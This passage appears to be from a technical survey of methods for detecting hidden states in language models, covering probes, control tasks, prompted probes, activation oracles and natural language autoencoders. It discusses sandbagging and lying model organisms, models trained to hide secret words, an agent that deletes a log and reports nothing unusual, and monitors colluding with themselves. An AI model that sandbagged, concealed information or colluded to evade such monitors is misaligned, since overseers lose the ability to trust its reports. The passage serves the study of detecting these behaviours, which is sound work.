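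EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that mean pooling generally beat last-token pooling on one collection of classification tasks and lost to it on another. Mean pooling can miss a few suspicious tokens in a long text because the other tokens pull the average down. If five tokens in a 10-token reply score 4 and the other five score −0.5, the mean is 1.75. In a 100-token reply with the same five suspicious tokens and 95 tokens that score −0.5, the mean is −0.275.

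An *attention probe* learns which tokens to count. It has a query vector q, which sets the weight of each token, and a value vector v, which scores it:

weight of token j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ exp(q · h_i)

score = Σ (weight of token j) × (v · h_j)

If q gives the five suspicious tokens high weights, the other 95 hardly affect the score. A probe can have several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and add up their scores.

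But attention probes have more to learn, so they can do worse. In EleutherAI's tests, probes with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling, while those with one head had mixed results. On the collection that favoured the last token, attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though an attention probe could in principle learn to read only the last token. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tried attention pooling on activations re-expressed to be comparable between models. Attention pooling did consistently worse than mean pooling when one class was much more common than the other. Balancing the classes helped a lot but did not close the gap. On the original activations, the two methods did about equally well.

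Long texts also cause problems for attention probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attention probes trained on short prompts raised too many alarms on long ones. The researchers replaced the weighted average with the highest token score for each head, or with the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. These probes handled long prompts better, and the best performed about as well as a language model that read the prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Because an attack request is visible in the text, these results provide little evidence about detecting hidden properties. The researchers also found that non-linear probes varied a lot with their random starting weights, so they trained many and kept those that did best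 on validation data.

Averaging activations across tokens can also hide which features occur together. Suppose an honest reply has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a lie has two tokens with activations (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both have a mean of (0.5, 0.5), so mean pooling can't distinguish them. But the average product of the two entries is 0 for the honest reply and 0.5 for the lie. *Covariance probes* use such products. A vector with 4,096 entries has more than 8 million distinct pairs of entries, so these probes first compress the activations, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes.

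Hollinsworth and colleagues combined this with information from several layers. All their probes use six, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The simplest design trains a separate probe on each layer and averages the scores of those that fit the training data well enough. Their covariance probe joins the layers' activations at each token, then compresses them. Their most flexible design, the *axial probe*, is a small transformer that alternates between attention across tokens and attention across layers. They assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families to train these probes.

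### When the probe computes the property itself

A more powerful probe can score higher by computing something the model never computed. Suppose a model's activations encode both that a tool reported three failed tests and that the model's reply claims success. A linear probe can add up evidence from the two but can't, in general, check whether they conflict. A small neural network can, so it could flag the contradiction even if the model had never compared the test results with the reply. That may be enough for someone who only wants to catch false reports, but it wouldn't show that the model had represented its claim as false.

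Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to tell the part of speech of each word. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

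| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it could learn random tags almost as well. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the MLP made it more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe at the time, didn't reliably help.

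A random-label score depends on both the probe and how easily the activations reveal which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task with a randomly initialised model in place of the trained one, and accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is too artificial, because a simple table of the words seen in training would solve it almost perfectly, while real language is more ambiguous.

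Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey, but a control task for lie detection must assign its random labels to something that recurs, such as a topic or a scenario. Random word tags can test a probe because the same words recur in the test sentences. If a researcher instead gave every transcript its own random label, any probe, however powerful, would score about 50% on new transcripts. A probe that easily learns random labels for scenarios could also learn which scenarios tend to contain lies.

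High selectivity doesn't show which property a probe detects. In Natarajan and colleagues' recipe, the instruction to be deceptive is plain text, and a highly selective linear probe might detect only that instruction.

### Hidden states and visible clues

*Sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, is a good test case because researchers often produce it by telling a model to do badly, so a probe can get a high score by detecting the instruction. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how much probes depend on such clues when detecting sandbagging, bias, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers normally filter out such text when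 they test text monitors, so a comparison that filters it only for the monitor gives the probe more information.

The researchers also trained model organisms that show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. Their AUROC results were:

| Behaviour | Revealing text present | Organisms that never mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

An AUROC of 0.51 is barely better than guessing. The organisms provide a cleaner test than filtering because their text contains no clues, and a clue anywhere in a transcript can affect the activations of later tokens through attention.

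The low scores have at least two possible explanations. The organisms' activations may contain no linear trace of sandbagging, or they may contain one that differs from the trace of an instruction to sandbag. A probe trained on other organisms might find such a trace. Either way, a score of 0.89 on transcripts with visible instructions is very weak evidence of how well the same probe would detect a model that had learned to underperform without them.

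Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the best evidence that a probe can work without visible clues. They tested two organisms that deny having the same goal, one falsely and one honestly. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on data similar to its training set, the probe caught 94% of the lies and falsely flagged 3% of the honest denials. It was trained on contextual falsehoods in other conversations, so it could not have memorised the two organisms. However, the test used only one pair, so some other difference between the organisms could still affect the score.

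The two studies tested different behaviours with very different probes, so this result doesn't contradict the ICML study. It does show that poor results for some linear probes aren't enough to determine what activations contain. It isn't yet clear how much of the difference comes from the probe's design and how much from the training data.

Much of the work in building a good training set is removing clues to the label other than the property itself. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used honest and sandbagging prompts of the same length, so that a probe could not rely on token positions. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced lies and honest replies and controlled for transcript length and number of messages. In most of their transcripts, they added a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" and filled in "Yes" or "No" themselves. An honest or dishonest first answer could be followed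 by either an honest or a dishonest second one, so neither the word "Yes" nor an earlier lie revealed the label. When the model had written some of the lies, they also included replies it had not written, in case the probe learned to recognise the model's style.

Some of the clues a probe responds to are hard to anticipate. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard deception probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation. The question was whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a reply that goes against what the role requires. On MASK questions about known facts, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies more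 often than the reverse. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found a similar problem with probes for test recognition, which mostly responded to the typical format of benchmarks.

### Information that the model doesn't use

Even if a probe finds a genuine internal state, that state may have no effect on the model's answers. Researchers test this by removing the probe's direction while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. With weights w, the calculation is

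h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.

In the two-dimensional example, w is (1, −1). For lie D at (4, 3), w · h is 1 and w · w is 2, so the new vector is (4, 3) − 0.5 × (1, −1) = (3.5, 3.5). The probe's score, x − y, is then zero, as it is for the other three replies. If the model still lied, it must have relied on something other than this direction.

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) applies this test to *truth probes*, which are trained to tell true statements from false ones. Ghosh asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. With the persona, the truth probes also scored these falsehoods as more true. This would make sense if the persona changed the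 model's internal representation of whether each statement is true, and that representation then determined the answer.

But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, yet it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. A probe can therefore closely predict a model's answers even when what it measures plays little part in producing them. Ghosh got similar results with full-sentence answers and with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning.

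Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Removing a direction may also leave much of the information behind. In the example, removing (1, −1) moves the honest replies to (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 2.5), and the lies to (1.5, 1.5) and (3.5, 3.5). A new probe that reads x would rank a lie above an honest reply in three of the four pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75, and the model could use the same leftover information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025) found that every method it tested traded off removing a concept completely against leaving everything else intact, and that non-linear methods were almost always more reliable than linear ones. Ghosh's result therefore shows that the removed directions carry little of the persona's effect, but the models could still have another representation of truth that influences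 their answers.

The persona result makes it hard to treat a truth probe's score as the model's belief. Suppose a model playing the scholar says that the Sun circles the Earth, and the probe scores the statement as true. A lie detector that looks for a mismatch between what the model says and how the probe scores it will not flag the statement. That may be correct, since the model is only playing a part. But if a model playing a loyal salesperson praises a faulty product, the probe might score the praise as true too, and the detector would miss a falsehood that matters to the buyer.

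Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a weaker shift. They created 15 historical personas and worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. For Charles Darwin, they compared falsehoods he would have accepted, such as that an invisible aether transmits light, with falsehoods on similar topics that he would have rejected. Fine-tuning a model to speak as the persona made it assert the accepted falsehoods, but barely moved their probe scores towards those of true statements. The accepted falsehoods still scored somewhat higher than the rejected ones, whichever method the researchers used to create the persona. The two studies used different models and statements, which may explain why Ghosh saw a larger shift.

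Sturgeon and colleagues also compared the probe's scores with the models' behaviour. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned Darwin largely withdrew its claim about the aether while staying in character. The researchers compared this with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Models with emergent misalignment defended their false claims about half the time, and their truth-probe scores also shifted further. For the persona models, a statement's probe score predicted whether the model would defend it. This is some evidence that the score tracks how committed a model is to a claim, though Sturgeon and colleagues caution that it may instead track how coherent or likely the statement seems.

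A probe can be useful even if what it reads doesn't cause the model's answers, just as a barometer helps predict storms without causing them. However, the correlation between the probe's score and the answers can break down when something else changes the answers, and a researcher who has only measured the correlation won't know when to expect that. Whether the probe reads a cause matters most to someone who wants to change the model, because pushing the model's activations along a direction it doesn't use won't make it more honest.

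### One direction or many

Probing assumes that a property such as deception corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Natarajan and colleagues tested this assumption by training 2,000 probes, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained a similar share, 71.0%. If every pair of instructions had led to the same deception direction, the wording would have mattered much less.

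They then wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, forgery and concealment, and compared the resulting probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using a small validation set, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each set gave 0.797. On the MASK questions about known facts, a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

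The 0.797 figure is too high as a forecast, because the researchers chose each probe by its results on the test itself. With 16 candidates, some would do well by luck. To check for this, the researchers split each set in half, picked the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, so a large part of the advantage was real.

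The evidence is weaker that the probes detect the specific kinds of deception they are named after. When the researchers generated new examples of each kind, the matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Many of the probes also gave similar scores. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another. Deception in this model therefore seems to involve several directions, but fewer than 16. Natarajan and colleagues recommend building a probe for the particular kind of deception an organisation fears. Hollinsworth and colleagues respond to the same finding by trying to cover many kinds at once, with more varied data and more flexible probes.

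To count directions another way, Boxo and colleagues asked models to write persuasive arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained a linear probe on the last token's activations to tell the two apart. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

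The count depends on which direction each round removes, so these numbers don't mean that the larger models have nearly 100 separate mechanisms for deception. In the two-dimensional example, removing the logistic regression's direction left enough information for a second probe to reach an AUROC of 0.75, so this method would count two directions. Removing the difference between the class means, (2, 0), leaves only y, which is 1 and 3 for both the honest replies and the lies. A second probe would then have nothing to detect, so the count would be one.

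In more dimensions too, a logistic regression can do no better than ignore the activations once the two classes it is fitted to have equal means. *LEACE*, by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, gives a formula that provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. Boxo and colleagues showed that information about the label is spread widely through the activations, so removing one probe's direction doesn't hide the label from the next probe. Some of the directions that later probes find may also reflect other differences between arguments for right and wrong answers, such as their topic or style. Boxo and colleagues also doubt that writing a wrong argument on request counts as true deception.

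### The diagonal argument

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues on logical grounds that no probe can detect truth perfectly. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. Take the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe scores it as false, the sentence is true, and if the probe scores it as true, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument applies to any probe that the language can describe, linear or not.

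Allowing degrees of truth helps only partly. If truth runs from 0 to 1 and the negation of a statement with value v has value 1 − v, then "This sentence is not true" needs a value x with x = 1 − x, which gives x = 0.5 and no contradiction. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" still leads to a contradiction. If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1. Otherwise, it is false and should score 0.

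Jansma also tried paradoxical sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, which he had trained on 120 labelled sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 new ordinary sentences correctly. Its scores for the paradoxical sentences were erratic, but it handled "This sentence is written in English", which refers to itself without paradox, without trouble.

The argument rules out a perfect truth detector, but it doesn't support the title's broader claim. A single direction could still classify every ordinary sentence correctly, since the contradiction arises only for sentences about the probe itself. The argument also doesn't favour asking over probing, because a model that must reply "Yes" or "No" to "Will you answer No to this question?" is wrong either way. Lie detectors also look for what a model believes, which can differ from what is true, and a denial such as "I don't make up citations" doesn't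 mention the probe, so it doesn't create the contradiction. The probe's ordinary mistakes are more informative in practice. The only test sentences it got wrong were about arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five".

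## Combining the two: probes read after a question, and models trained to describe activations

A probe can also read the activations that a question produces. The researcher adds a question such as "Did you make up any citations?" to the end of a transcript, runs the model over the whole text, and applies the probe where the reply would begin. This is called a *prompted probe*, or follow-up probe. As in self-report, the model has to interpret the question, but the researcher ignores the answer it would give and trains the probe on labelled examples to tell positive cases from negative ones.

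Adding the question helps when the evidence lies far back in the text. Suppose an AI agent deletes a log file early in a long task and later reports that nothing unusual happened. A probe on the last token of the report may find little trace of the deletion. If the text ends with a question about deleted files, the model's attention blocks can carry that information to the final tokens, because it is useful for predicting the reply. The question can also help when the information is only implicit in the weights. While a model that invents citations explains how to cook pasta, its activations may contain nothing about citations, but a question about them can trigger a computation that uses what the model learned in training.

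However, a prompted probe reads the model's state after the question, when little of the earlier state may be left, as Martorell and Bianchi found. It therefore can't show whether the model already represented its situation as a test before the question.

Some studies train a probe without a question and add the question only at test time. Cooney and colleagues instead trained their Did-You-Lie probe on the token that answers the question.

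### Subtracting the scores of two replies

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't let the model choose its reply to the follow-up question. They append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the model once with "Yes" filled in as the reply and once with "No". If the earlier answer was a lie, "Yes" is a second lie and "No" is a confession. If the earlier answer was honest, "Yes" is true and "No" is false. The *contrast score* is the difference between the probe's scores for the two versions:

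contrast score = s(transcript, question, "Yes") − s(transcript, question, "No"),

where s is higher when the probe detects a falsehood.

The subtraction cancels any bias that the transcript adds to both scores. Suppose a probe scores everything in a crime story 3 points too high, whether or not the reply is honest:

| Earlier answer | Score with "Yes" | Score with "No" | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
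| Lie in a crime story | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Honest answer in a crime story | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Lie in an ordinary chat | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

With the "Yes" scores alone, the honest answer falls between the two lies, so no threshold separates it from both. The contrast score is 1.5 for both lies and −1.0 for the honest answer, because the 3 extra points appear in both columns and cancel. If the probe also gave the word "Yes" a higher score in every transcript, all the contrast scores would shift by the same amount and stay in the same order.

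For their simpler probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues turn each score into a probability before subtracting, which makes the cancellation incomplete. In the example, the lie in the ordinary chat would get 0.62 − 0.27 = 0.35. The lie in the crime story would get only about 0.07, because its two probabilities, roughly 0.98 and 0.90, are both close to 1 and leave little room for a difference.

For some questions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", the lie is "No", so the subtraction is reversed. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared this question with a vaguer one about the user's intent and a more specific one about hidden side tasks, using the same agent transcripts. The choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. A small model may not understand the question well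 enough for its activations to represent the relevant information.

### A comparison on GPT-4o

In 2025, Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI tested asking, probing and prompted probing on the same data. They used a version of GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models, so the gaps between the methods may be different in newer models.

Tillman and Mossing's first dataset had 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for restricted content, and they used the labels for harassment and violence. For the second, GPT-4o gave five answers to each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult for that model. They kept only the questions whose five answers were all right or all wrong, and trained and tested on about 10,000 of the resulting question-answer pairs. The third dataset had about 10,000 film reviews, half of them positive.

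In the prompted versions, Tillman and Mossing followed the passage with a request to evaluate whether it contained, for example, violence, and to answer "Yes" or "No". They scored the answer as the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", as with the self-report logit. The prompted probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the prompt, about three-quarters of the way through the model's layers. The ordinary probe used the last token with no request added. Because they rewrote conversations as plain text with speaker labels before adding the request, asking was closer to text monitoring than to self-report, even when GPT-4o was judging an answer it had written.

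With enough labelled examples, probes outperformed asking the model, most clearly at detecting wrong answers to SimpleQA questions. Prompted probes needed the fewest examples, and their lead over ordinary probes was largest when examples were scarce.

The SimpleQA result may partly reflect how Tillman and Mossing chose the questions. Because all five answers to a question had the same label, a probe could do well by recognising which questions GPT-4o usually gets wrong, without assessing the answer. No question appeared in both the training and test sets, so the probe couldn't memorise individual questions, but it could still learn which topics were hard.

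Prompted probes also generalized well to new kinds of text. Tillman and Mossing trained some probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and trained others on single messages and tested them on conversations. Across the four comparisons, prompted probes did at least as well on the new text as ordinary probes that were equally accurate on familiar text.

A third kind of probe used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of about 64 features from a dictionary of roughly 500,000. The researchers took each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage and trained a classifier on these values. With plenty of labelled examples, these probes did about as well as prompted ones, although they didn't use the question. They can only collect information that some token already encodes in nearly linear form. Tillman and Mossing therefore suspect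 that the question mostly gathers information already present in the passage's activations, and that information implicit in the weights added little. That is plausible for harassment or violence, which are visible in the text, but it may not hold for a goal that training has put in the weights.

Tillman and Mossing trained a second classifier on the prompted probe's score and the model's own yes-or-no score, but it did no better than the better of those scores alone. In their short summary of the work, they identify the prompted probe itself as the combination that beats asking or probing alone. They also looked for a direction in the prompted activations without using labels, and it never did better than the model's answer.

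Putting 1 to 32 labelled examples in the prompt did not improve the model's answers either. For harassment and violence, more examples made the answers worse, possibly because the passages were often hundreds of tokens long. The probes could therefore learn from labels in a way that the prompted model could not. Fine-tuning the model on the same labels would have been a fairer test, but Tillman and Mossing did not try it. They mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger and different dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods.

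They also think their results understate how well asking can work, because they put little effort into wording the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering. Many current models do reason first, which could help the answer more than the probe.

### What each method requires

The choice between these methods depends on what a researcher has available:

| Method | Labelled examples | Extra computation per text | Access |
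|---|---|---|---|
| Printed answer | None | Question and reply | Ordinary use of the model |
| Self-report logit | Enough to set a threshold | Question | Token probabilities |
| Ordinary probe | Many | Almost none if the model has just written the text | Activations |
| Prompted probe | Fewer | Question, and sometimes a second reading of the text | Activations |

Companies that sell access to a model usually don't let customers read its activations, so outside researchers can use probes mainly on models with downloadable weights.

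The extra computation also depends on where the question goes. Suppose a company wants to check a 2,000-token conversation for ten properties, with a 50-token question for each. If every question comes after the conversation, the model can process the conversation once and then each question separately, which takes 2,500 tokens in total. If each question also comes before the conversation, the model has to process the conversation again for every question, which takes more than 20,000 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question both before and after the text improved prompted probes only slightly.

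Asking also depends on the model's cooperation. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model used to monitor its own output might collude with itself and pass unsafe text as safe. The monitoring question could itself trigger the collusion. A prompted probe has the same weakness because it uses the same question, but an ordinary probe adds nothing to the text, so it can't trigger collusion. Tillman and Mossing took their good results on wrong answers as a sign that this was not yet a problem, but they did not test a model that had been under strong pressure to collude.

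Josh Engels, who worked on the Gemini probes with Kramár, thinks a language model is the better classifier in most cases. Engels makes exceptions when cost matters and for properties such as deception or test recognition, where the model's output may not be trustworthy. Probes can also help when a model has the relevant knowledge but nobody can find a prompt that specifies the property exactly, since labelled examples can specify it instead. They may help too when a model has information about how likely it is to be right but states its confidence badly. On calibration, Engels cites *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), in which Liu, Casper and colleagues found that probes sometimes beat prompting mainly because they were better calibrated.

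Untrustworthy output is a good reason not to rely on a model's self-reports. It is a weaker reason to avoid monitoring the model's text, because a separate, trusted model can read the transcript. This works only if the transcript contains evidence of the hidden property.

### Activation oracles

A probe can detect only the property its labels define. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt specifies the layer the activations came from and includes a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

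After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one of the studied model's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the formula shortens it to (0, 5), so h′ is (3, 9). Activations from different layers vary a lot in length, and the rescaling means that they all enter the oracle at a similar strength.

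Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first kind, the activations came from a conversation in which the model was told to behave a certain way, and the oracle answered questions about that behaviour, such as the assistant's tone. The second kind were yes-or-no questions made from existing classification datasets. The third kind gave the oracle activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and asked it to predict the text just before or after them. These examples need no labels, so researchers can make as many as they like. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

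None of the training activations came from a fine-tuned model, but the oracle could still reveal some of what fine-tuning had added. In one test, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained on the original Gemma named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that used the model's internals. On two of three tests with secrets, oracles matched or beat the best method that used only prompts and replies.

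An oracle's answer comes from a different model than the one being studied, so it isn't a self-report. The model that gives hints has learned to keep its secret word hidden, while the oracle never had that training and receives only the activations. Introspection adapters, by contrast, train a model to report on itself.

As with self-report, an oracle can answer badly and still contain a useful signal. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's written answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, so the near-chance results reported earlier were mostly due to a badly placed threshold.

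### Natural language autoencoders

Supervised training for an oracle requires questions with known answers, and researchers rarely know everything an activation encodes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that avoids this problem by training two models together. The *verbalizer* writes a description of a single activation, and the *reconstructor* predicts the original activation from the description alone. If the prediction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

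Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation, h, and its reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖².

The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

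Both models start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received such an activation as input. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

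The next stage used reinforcement learning instead of Claude's descriptions. The verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation and got a higher reward for those that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to its starting point, which helped keep the text readable. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

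The verbalizer describes activations without being asked a question, so its descriptions can include things that researchers had not thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and in one case before anything in the message suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

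Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons why a verbalizer's description may be better than a follow-up question, especially for detecting whether a model recognised a test. A question lets the model reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it had not drawn while writing. The verbalizer sees only one activation, so it has less opportunity to do this. A follow-up answer also depends on the model's honesty, whereas the verbalizer is rewarded for describing the activation fully. The researchers present both advantages as likely rather than proven.

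The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens. A linear probe would need only one weighted sum per token.

### Checking whether a description is a guess

Models that describe activations can make things up. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the public oracles for Qwen3 and found that their answers were often too vague to disprove. When pushed for details, the oracles confidently gave false ones. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess, because they never learned to express uncertainty.

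An oracle may answer correctly without reading the hidden property directly from the activations. In *text inversion*, it reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and infers the answer from that text, as any reader of the transcript could. Because the oracle is also a capable language model, it may already know the answer or guess it easily.

One way to rule out text inversion is to ask for something the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 fictional people. They then ran each model on a sentence that gave only a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food and other details. For the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for a model with no oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had been trained on activations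 of the original models, so their training couldn't have taught them the invented facts. But asking the fine-tuned models directly worked much better in this test, which involved no concealment: they answered more than 80% of such questions correctly.

The same test would be less convincing for an autoencoder that starts as a copy of the suspect model, because the verbalizer's own weights may contain the secret. Giving the verbalizer activations from a copy of the model without the secret would be a useful control. If it still mentioned the secret, the information would have to come from the verbalizer.

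Another check is to give a text-only model the same question and the full transcript. Bauer and colleagues did this by asking why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An oracle that received only the last activation scored 1.26 out of 5. With activations from the last 50 tokens, it scored 2.10 and beat Qwen3-8B reading the text.

Guesses also tend to vary, so researchers can sample several answers to each question and keep an answer only when most samples agree. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree left answers for only 19.4% of the items, but 94.3% of those answers were right. Out of 1,000 items, that is about 183 correct answers, compared with 466 without the requirement. This method doesn't remove wrong guesses that the oracle makes consistently.

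Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern in their autoencoder's descriptions. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Broad themes were also more reliable than details. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer might get the dynasty right but name a source that the text didn't mention. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. These tests cover only claims about the text, because researchers can check those directly. Claims about what the model is thinking could be either more or less accurate than these.

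The verbalizer could also pass information to the reconstructor in a code that people can't read. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Editing a description is one way to test claims about the model's thinking. The researchers reconstructed activations from an original description and an edited one, then steered the model with the difference. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they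 steered it in a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so it probably changed something the model used to choose. But the model's preference for even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Linear probes are still hard to beat on narrow questions with enough labelled examples. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracles further on specific classification tasks, and the oracles consistently failed to outperform simple linear probes. The researchers recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model changed its answer, but note that reading the model's written reasoning often gives the same explanation.

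## Confidence and factual knowledge

When a language model gets a fact wrong, a probe on its activations sometimes gets it right. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu and colleagues give the example of a model asked whether Sting is a police officer. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while a linear probe favoured "no". Some researchers had compared such cases to lying, since the model seemed to know one thing and print another. Liu and colleagues looked for other explanations, using two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions with two possible answers each. They sorted the disagreements by how confident each method was:

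| Kind of disagreement | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confident and wrong | Unsure |
| "Deception" | Confident and wrong | Confident and right |
| Heterogeneity | Confident and right on some questions, unsure on others | Unsure on the former, confident and right on the latter |

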